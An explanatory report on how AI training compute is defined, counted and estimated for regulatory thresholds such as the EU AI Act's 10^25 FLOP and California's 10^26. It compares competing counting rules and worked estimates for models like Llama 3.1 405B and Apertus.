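# How Accurately Can AI Training Compute Be Measured and Verified?

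## What is training compute, and why do laws depend on it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023 governments have used it to decide which models need closer oversight. A developer whose model passes a set number of operations takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety framework. The thresholds in current law go up to 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count for each model comes from its developer, and no regulator counts the operations independently.

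### The arithmetic of training

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The computer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, it multiplies these lists by the parameters and adds up the products, layer after layer. The forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token.

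At first the predictions are close to random. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then works back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the mistake. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because every layer needs two sets of products: one to work out how its own parameters should change, and one to hand the error down to the layer below. The computer then shifts all the parameters slightly and moves on to more text. Two operations forward and four backward give a well-known rule of thumb, for models that use all their parameters on every token:

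training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

That long run over general text is called pre-training. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Using the finished model is called inference and needs only forward passes.

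Most of these operations are on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second, and people often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used both measures. It set a threshold for models in total operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that it set another for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second.

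Training runs on accelerators, chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once. The widely used Nvidia H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Training runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The fraction of the peak achieved is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so they would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10^26.

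A chip's speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number (16 in FP16, eight in FP8, four in FP4). Shorter formats are less precise, but they need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can run them faster. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. A multiplication counts as one operation in either format, so the same training compute can take about half the chip time in the 8-bit format. Estimating operations from chip-hours therefore requires knowing which format the chips used.

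### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

| Instrument | Threshold | Effect of passing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on the AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, plus a test of what the model generates | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Non-binding guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Model counts as a "frontier model" | Enacted September 2025 |
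| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Model counts as a "frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Duty to notify the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

The EU's threshold is backed by the most extensive obligations and enforcement powers. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, marks no changes to this article from the recent amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative computation is still presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict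 their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and helps developers tell whether their model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP fails that second requirement. A speech-transcription model trained with the same compute meets both, but still falls outside the rules if transcription is all it does well. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which is about 17 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb above. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a relative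 threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany were pressing to raise the 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

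California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, in almost identical words. California's law, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model above the threshold or has started to, so the law can cover a company before its model is finished. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, chiefly publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

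New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment negotiated with lawmakers, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier article with one that uses California's definition and revenue test. On 24 October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

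Proposed treaties go further, because most of their limits are bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them, four of which specify a compute limit. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and both Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues above 10^27. How hard verification will be depends on where in this thousandfold range the limit is set. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for most of a year. Scher and colleagues also want monitoring of training from 10^22 FLOP upward, and of any cluster as large as 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in an ordinary server room and, at 40% utilisation, reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

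### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute is easier to use in a law than capabilities are, even though capabilities seem the more sensible thing to regulate. The European Commission considered using capabilities to define general-purpose models, but concluded that a precise list of them was not feasible. Capability tests also have to wait until a model has been trained. Training compute is a single number, and developers know it roughly in advance because they must reserve the chips. EU law relies on this advance knowledge. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that they will cross the legal threshold.

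*(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing laws on training compute. Compute tracks capability because of empirical patterns known as scaling laws, in which using more operations to train larger models on more data reliably reduces their prediction errors. It is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually get a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can keep small companies and universities out of scope. At 40% utilisation and Heim's assumed price of $1.80 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million in chip time and 10^23 FLOP about $125,000. Heim also lists external verifiability as an advantage, though more as a possibility than an established fact. For instance, cloud companies could check a customer's total usage without seeing the model or its data.

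The main objection is that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Epoch AI, a research institute, made this argument in a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers then found that a modest amount of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems could produce very large gains. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, also weakens the link, because the small model's operation count excludes the compute used to train the large one. Longer reasoning at inference and access to software tools raise performance further without adding to training compute.

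Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. They reply that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it a filter and a trigger. Epoch AI also thinks compute can still serve this purpose, at least while the most capable models come from the biggest spenders. This defence works better for false alarms than for misses. A developer in the EU can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is unremarkable. The Commission can individually designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but someone has to notice the model first. California's definition of a frontier model has no such provision and depends only on the operation count.

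### Who supplies the number

Even a threshold that only triggers scrutiny requires an estimate of training compute. In the EU, the developer chooses a method and makes the estimate. If the result is above 10^25, the developer reports it to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. If the result is below, the developer reports nothing but keeps tracking its total. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, can request technical documentation that covers computing resources and energy use, but the developer writes that too. Evaluating the finished model would not verify the estimate either, because the model's files show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens it was trained on or how many times it was trained on them.

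The American state laws require even less. Both require a transparency report for each new frontier model, covering items such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A company works out privately whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and if it decides that it has not, neither law requires it to show anyone the calculation. Public figures are little help because, as Heim notes, leading developers have largely stopped publishing their training compute, and the numbers in circulation for recent models are outsiders' estimates.

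Ansari reviewed the EU, US federal and British arrangements and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the compute a developer reports, or of confirming that it had disclosed every relevant run. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify which developers the law covers.

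### Definition, accuracy and confirmation

Doubts about a declared figure come in three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

A training compute figure may be poorly defined. Two honest engineers can report different totals for the same model if, for example, only one counts the operations used to generate artificial training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Only a stricter counting rule would help, because better instruments would not settle which operations to include.

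A figure may be well defined and still inaccurate. Measurement specialists distinguish between error and uncertainty. The error is the difference between the measured value and the true one. If a run really took 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer declares 9.6 × 10^24, the declared figure is about 6% too low. The error is normally unknown, because calculating it requires the true value. The developer can, however, state the uncertainty, which is how far the true value might reasonably lie from the declared one, given everything known about how the estimate was made. With an uncertainty of 10% either way, the true total in this example could be on either side of the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines tolerate an error margin of 30%. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the uncertainty that comes from random scatter, but it doesn't correct a fault that pushes every reading in the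 same direction, such as a utilisation figure that is too low throughout.

Finally, a figure may be well defined and accurate even if no one outside the company can confirm it. A stated uncertainty is informative only if the estimate is honest. A developer that knows its run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24 with an uncertainty of 5%, and its false figure would look more careful than an honest competitor's. Detecting the false figure requires evidence that the developer does not control.

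## Which operations count towards the total?

Metrologists, who study measurement, call the quantity being measured the measurand, and they define it before choosing an instrument. The length of a steel bar is not fully defined without a temperature, because steel expands as it warms. Two laboratories measuring the same bar with perfect rulers will report different lengths if one works at 20 °C and the other at 30 °C, though neither has made a mistake. Definitional uncertainty comes from an incomplete definition like this one, and it sets a lower limit on the uncertainty of any result.

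For training compute, the definition is the counting rule, and the total for the same model can differ severalfold from one rule to another.

### Four counting rules

The European Commission bases its enforcement on a rule in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The annex gives training compute two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it means cumulative compute, or all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The broader meaning comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, which names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission gives examples of what to include and exclude because it considers a complete list infeasible when techniques change so fast.

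*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a narrower rule that would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model a developer finally deploys. Under this rule, a doubtful case counts if the computation updates those parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

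The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published a short *Issue Brief* in May 2024 that contains no rule for synthetic data, reinforcement learning or distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest rule, which is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project. It exempts free, open resources made by others and work that only reduces risks to society.

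### Data that models generate

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. If the data is not public, the Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

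Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data. They compare it to compiling a dataset, since the text can later train other models. They also doubt that anyone could count it consistently. A developer that keeps one generated sample in 100 uses ten times as much compute per kept sample as one that keeps one in 10. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems with undisclosed compute. They concede that recital 111 supports counting synthetic data generation, which it mentions by name.

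Casper and colleagues count the compute used to create datasets but exempt open data that a developer obtains free from others. They note that a developer could exploit this exemption by openly releasing parts of its own unfinished project, and they therefore still count anything it released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. The Commission's exemption for public data has no such condition. As worded, it would let a developer publish its synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total.

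Reinforcement learning also trains a model on generated material, in this case the model's own attempts at a task, known as rollouts. Erben and colleagues count rollouts because they depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99.8% of the compute. The Commission does not mention rollouts by name, but its general rule seems to cover them, since they contribute to capabilities and are in effect private synthetic data.

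In language models the ratio is less extreme. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation adds a third to the compute used for updates. If it trains on one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token it keeps, more than three times the six used to train on that token. Whether generation is counted matters more as reinforcement learning grows. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used about 20% of its compute on post-training, and Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have anticipated the shift a year earlier.

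Some distinctions are hard to draw but barely affect the total. In direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues exclude the work of writing and grading the answers, which other developers could reuse, but include the passes in which a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it was to give each answer. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, this fine-tuning, including those passes, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the model it was built on took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 80,000 times as much.

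### Distillation and reused weights

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues would also leave that compute out, but they would count the teacher's forward passes when the teacher supplies training signals directly to the student. They list distillation among the problems that still need work.

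Casper and colleagues count the teacher's training towards the student's total, because the student's abilities depend on it. They criticise DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of less than $6 million for leaving out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the model it had learned from. But under this rule, a company that distils ten small models from one large one would add the same compute to all ten totals, and none of those totals would indicate much about how capable the small model is. Erben and colleagues note more generally that nobody has a reliable way to convert an auxiliary model's contribution into a number of operations.

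Readers of the EU rules have disagreed about whether distillation counts. *GPAI Consultation*, a response to the European Commission's 2025 consultation from FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, complained that this was unclear and gave the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model that Meta built for distillation. The final guidelines exempted the training of parent models. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, read them as counting the original model's compute towards distilled versions when deciding whether those versions are general-purpose models.

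A developer can also reuse a model's weights (its learned parameters) directly, for example by averaging several models into one or starting a new run from an existing model. The Commission adds the compute that trained those weights to the total. Erben and colleagues do much the same for averaged models, counting a shared base once and adding the separate training of each branch. But they would count only the largest component's compute when a developer assembles existing models into a larger one. A model assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way and suggest revisiting the rule if that happens.

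The Frontier Model Forum decides whether to add up the compute for a system's parts by looking at whether they were trained together. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result as a whole, all the compute counts towards one total. A chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together count as two models, each with its own total.

### Failed runs, safety work and later training

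Three of the four rules exclude failed runs and small-scale experiments. The Commission reasons that this compute improves the final model only through what people learn from it. Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions are part of the search that produced the final model.

If the total is meant to indicate capability, excluding failed runs makes sense, because the model gains little from them. But the exclusion makes the total harder to verify, because a cluster's total chip time no longer matches the declared figure and the developer decides which chip-hours to label as experiments.

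The sources split differently on whether to count safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from the data, so that developers are not penalised for doing them. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an auditable report. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety training often improves capabilities too. The Commission exempts purely diagnostic work, including evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), but has no general exemption for safety training.

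Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later changes by the same developer count as part of the same model, even after release. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore cross the threshold if later updates added more than 10^24. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that under the draft, a developer's own modifications could create a new model. The final rule includes training after release, which fits awkwardly with recital 111's reference to activities before deployment.

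When another company modifies the model, the one-third rule applies. If that company can neither find out nor estimate the original training compute, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. To limit the number of reports, the Frontier Model Forum would have a developer with several variants of one base model above a threshold report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

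### Which arithmetic counts

After choosing which activities to include, a developer has to decide what counts as one operation. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum in a single step, called a fused multiply-add. Counting this step as one operation rather than two would halve every total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because chip makers do so in their specifications.

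Chips can also execute more operations than the model requires. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they execute eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. The Commission and the Forum exclude recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues regard the exclusion as a loophole and would count all the operations the chips execute. A chip's counters would include the repeated operations, so a verifier who relied on them would have to subtract those operations under the EU rule.

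Minor operations matter less because matrix multiplications dominate training. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. This would reduce paperwork but add uncertainty about what the total includes. A developer with a full count of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could leave out almost a fifth and report about 9.7 × 10^24.

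The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. US export controls on chips instead use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format, because halving the number of bits doubles the chip's speed. If the 10^25 threshold also weighted operations by their number of bits, counting a 16-bit operation as one, a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 8-bit operations would count as 8 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold.

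The two measures have different purposes. Export rules are used to compare what chips could do, and weighting operations by bit length gives a chip a similar score whichever format its buyer uses. A training threshold is meant to track the finished model's capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. They extend this reasoning to 8-bit formats but do not discuss 4-bit training, so counting 4-bit operations equally is more of an assumption.

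They also depart from equal counting when they discuss BitNet, a design that stores each weight in a single bit. They suggest replacing the six in the usual formula with as little as 0.16, which would cut the declared total by a factor of nearly 40. But they derive the new figure from the energy each operation uses, and lower energy use does not mean fewer operations. California's law explicitly counts integer operations. The EU's position on them is less clear, because its threshold refers to floating-point operations and the Commission's rule on formats mentions only floating-point precision.

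Sparse models use only some of their parameters on each token. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, counting all of them would inflate the total 20-fold. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones, as does Epoch AI. They do the same for 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero and Nvidia's chips can skip the zeros. Casper and colleagues would count multiplications by zero that the hardware carries out anyway, so the two approaches give different totals only when the chip doesn't skip the zeros.

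### One model, four totals

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 13 trillion tokens. A 400-billion-parameter teacher, which the developer had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, generated two trillion tokens to supply part of that data. The developer has not published any of this text. During reinforcement learning, the model generates five trillion tokens and trains on one trillion of them. The chips recompute all activations during pre-training, and failed runs and experiments use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

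| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Rollouts | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 11.0 × 10^24 |
| Recomputed activations | 2 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 13.6 × 10^24 |
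| Failed runs and experiments | Assumed | 2.0 × 10^24 | 15.6 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 24.0 × 10^24 | 39.6 × 10^24 |

Counting only parameter updates gives a total of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would add the rollouts, which raises the total to 9.4 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold. The Commission's rule also includes the synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and puts the model over the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count every row, for a total of about 4 × 10^25, nearly five times the count for parameter updates alone.

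The developer could honestly report any of the four totals, since each is exact under its own rules. The Commission's 30% margin does not cover the differences between them, because it allows for difficulty in estimating the total, not for the developer's choice of what to include. The developer could even change its legal position without changing the model by publishing the synthetic data, since the Commission's exemption would then apparently bring the total back down to 9.4 × 10^24.

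### How broad a rule can be

Casper and colleagues argue for broad inclusion because developers can shift compute into whatever a rule leaves out. If the teacher model's training doesn't count, a company near the threshold has a reason to put more compute into the teacher model and less into the student model. Counting the whole project removes that incentive, and regulators no longer have to judge how much each activity contributed to the final model.

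A developer may not be able to measure everything on the list. Suppose the teacher in the example belonged to another company, and the developer bought the two trillion tokens through that company's API. The developer would have the text and an invoice, but would not know how many parameters the teacher has, which chips produced the text or how many drafts the seller's system discarded. Erben and colleagues point out that measurement based on chip usage works only for hardware the developer controls, and that this limits what a definition can feasibly include.

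Casper and colleagues accept estimates in such cases. A developer could work back from the market price of compute, but the result would be rough. At Heim's price of $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a bill of $10 million corresponds to 8 × 10^24 FLOP if all the money pays for chip time. If half the price is the seller's margin and the chips run at 10% utilisation while generating text, it corresponds to only 10^24 FLOP. Partly because such estimates are rough, Casper and colleagues also want a separate legal threshold for development cost, which an auditor can check from invoices even when nobody can count the operations.

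Leaving out purchased compute would be simpler, but it would favour companies that buy synthetic data over those that generate their own. Partly to avoid this distinction, Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data whether it is bought or generated in-house. Casper and colleagues would instead require companies to itemise their compute, explain how they made each estimate and justify each exemption. A regulator could use the seven rows of the table above to recalculate the total under any of the four rules, which it could not do from the single figure of 1.1 × 10^25 in an EU notification.

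## How is training compute estimated, with and without the developer's records?

Once a counting rule settles which operations to include, a developer can calculate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. With good records, the two results can agree to within 20%. Researchers outside the company rarely have those records, so they have to guess some of the inputs or infer the total from the model's performance. Their estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

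### Counting operations from the model's design

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token follows from the arithmetic of a single layer. Suppose a layer turns 1,000 numbers into 2,000. It has one parameter for each pair of input and output, or two million. Each output is the sum of 1,000 products, which takes 1,000 multiplications and about 1,000 additions. The 2,000 outputs therefore take about four million operations, or two per parameter. A forward pass through a model with N parameters thus takes about 2N operations per token.

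The backward pass needs two sets of products of the same size in every layer, so it takes 4N and the two passes together take 6N. Over D tokens of training, the compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

Changing the parameters adds very little compute because developers usually add up the corrections from a large batch of text and apply them all at once, as Epoch AI explains in its 2022 guide to estimating compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the same reasoning to compare early language models.

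D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats, so text used twice counts twice. N includes only active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far over the EU threshold.

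A mistake about units is harder to spot. *UberWeb* puts SmolLM3-3B, a small open model trained on 11 trillion tokens, at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives 9.9 × 10^22 for the same model and number of tokens. The second paper apparently counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The same table gives 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP for running an eight-billion-parameter model forward over 1.7 trillion tokens, which is one operation per parameter per token instead of two.

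### Where the formula fails

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in its sequence. Longer sequences require more comparisons, even if the number of parameters stays the same. If each token is a list of d numbers and the sequence has L tokens, comparing one token with all the others takes about 2Ld operations per layer, and blending the results takes another 2Ld. The backward pass triples the total to 12Ld.

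Each token in a language model attends only to earlier tokens, which on average make up half the sequence. Software that skips the other half needs only 6Ld operations. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares published formulas and finds that they differ mainly in how they treat attention. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula fits software that skips the unused half, while the later formulas of Narayanan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues count both halves.

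Attention is usually a small part of total training compute, but its share varies. The compute used for attention grows in proportion to a model's width, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so small models spend relatively more on attention. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a study of training software written by AI, puts attention at 18.8% of the operations for a model with half a billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% of pre-training, partly because the developer prevented attention between unrelated documents packed into the same sequence.

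Attention adds much more compute when sequences are very long. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. If the software skips the unused half of the attention calculation, attention adds about 4% to 6N at 8,192 tokens per sequence and 67% at 131,072 tokens. Erben and colleagues advise switching to a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

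The formula also fails when a model uses the same parameters several times on one input. An image model, for example, may apply a small filter at every position in a picture. A layer with 2,000 parameters, applied at 40,000 positions, takes 160 million operations in the forward pass, whereas 2N would give 4,000. Epoch AI recommends counting the connections in such networks instead of the parameters. Overestimates are smaller. When a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, Erben and colleagues count four operations per frozen parameter instead of six, because there is no need to calculate how to change it.

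### Counting from chips and time

The hardware method starts from the most that the chips could have done. The manufacturer's datasheet gives a peak rate for each number format. Multiplying that rate by the number of chips and the training time in seconds gives a ceiling, and multiplying the ceiling by utilisation gives the estimate:

C = chips × peak rate × time × utilisation

Developers often report the number of chips and the time as a single figure in GPU-hours, since GPUs are the most common kind of accelerator. The peak rate has to match the number format. For the H100, Nvidia gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit.

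Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to estimate its training compute by both methods. The model's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion training tokens, up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and a utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training. Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page and Nvidia reproduce, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours.

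| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | Adds attention, with about 5% of training on 131,000-token sequences | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count with the whole attention grid | As above, with 12Ld per layer instead of 6Ld | 4.35 × 10^25 |
| Chips and time | 3.084 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

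Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% less than the detailed count. Erben and colleagues consider a gap of this size too small to matter and recommend 6ND for most purposes. Recalculating their figure with 6Ld operations per layer gives 4.07 × 10^25, so they seem to have left out the unused half of the attention grid. They probably still overstate attention slightly, because Meta lengthened its sequences in six stages, so not all of that 5% was at full length, and because it blocked attention between documents.

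The hardware estimate is 16% higher than 6ND. Lost time may explain much of the difference. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reports that the run spent just over 90% of the time on useful training. If the GPU-hours include this lost time, removing it lowers the estimate to about 4.0 × 10^25. The model card defines training time as the total GPU time required to train the model, which might also include post-training.

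### The same calculation for Apertus

Apertus is a more recent open model from a group of Swiss public institutions. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes a version with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developers' more detailed count gives 6.74 × 10^24. The developers also report about six million GPU-hours on Grace-Hopper chips, whose peak 16-bit speed is about the same as the H100's.

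Utilisation can be calculated from the training speed. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens per second. By the detailed count, each token required 4.5 × 10^11 operations, so each chip performed about 3.25 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 33% of its peak. At that rate, six million chip-hours come to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, within 4% of the detailed count.

The agreement between the two totals doesn't test the number of operations per token, because both totals use it. If the developers had miscounted it by a factor of two, both totals would be wrong by that factor and would still agree. The comparison does show that the speed, the hours and the amount of data are consistent. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, six million GPU-hours is enough for 15.6 trillion tokens, and the developers report 15 trillion.

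Someone who knew only the GPU-hours would have to assume a utilisation rate. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs, which puts Apertus between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range exceeds the EU threshold.

The choice of hours matters just as much. The six million GPU-hours exclude time lost to failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers also estimate that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, allowing for overheads. At 33% utilisation, those hours give 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 50% too high and again over the threshold. Hours that include lost time need a utilisation averaged over the same period. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included.

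Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the developers have since continued pre-training the 70-billion-parameter model on about two trillion more tokens. By the 6ND formula, this adds 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a cumulative total of about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP before any post-training.

### How well the methods agree

In its 2022 guide, Epoch AI applied both methods to the few models for which it had enough information. The results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most, which it rounded to "within a factor of 2". Erben and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and found similar results. Neither comparison covers developers who disclose little, whose figures could be less consistent.

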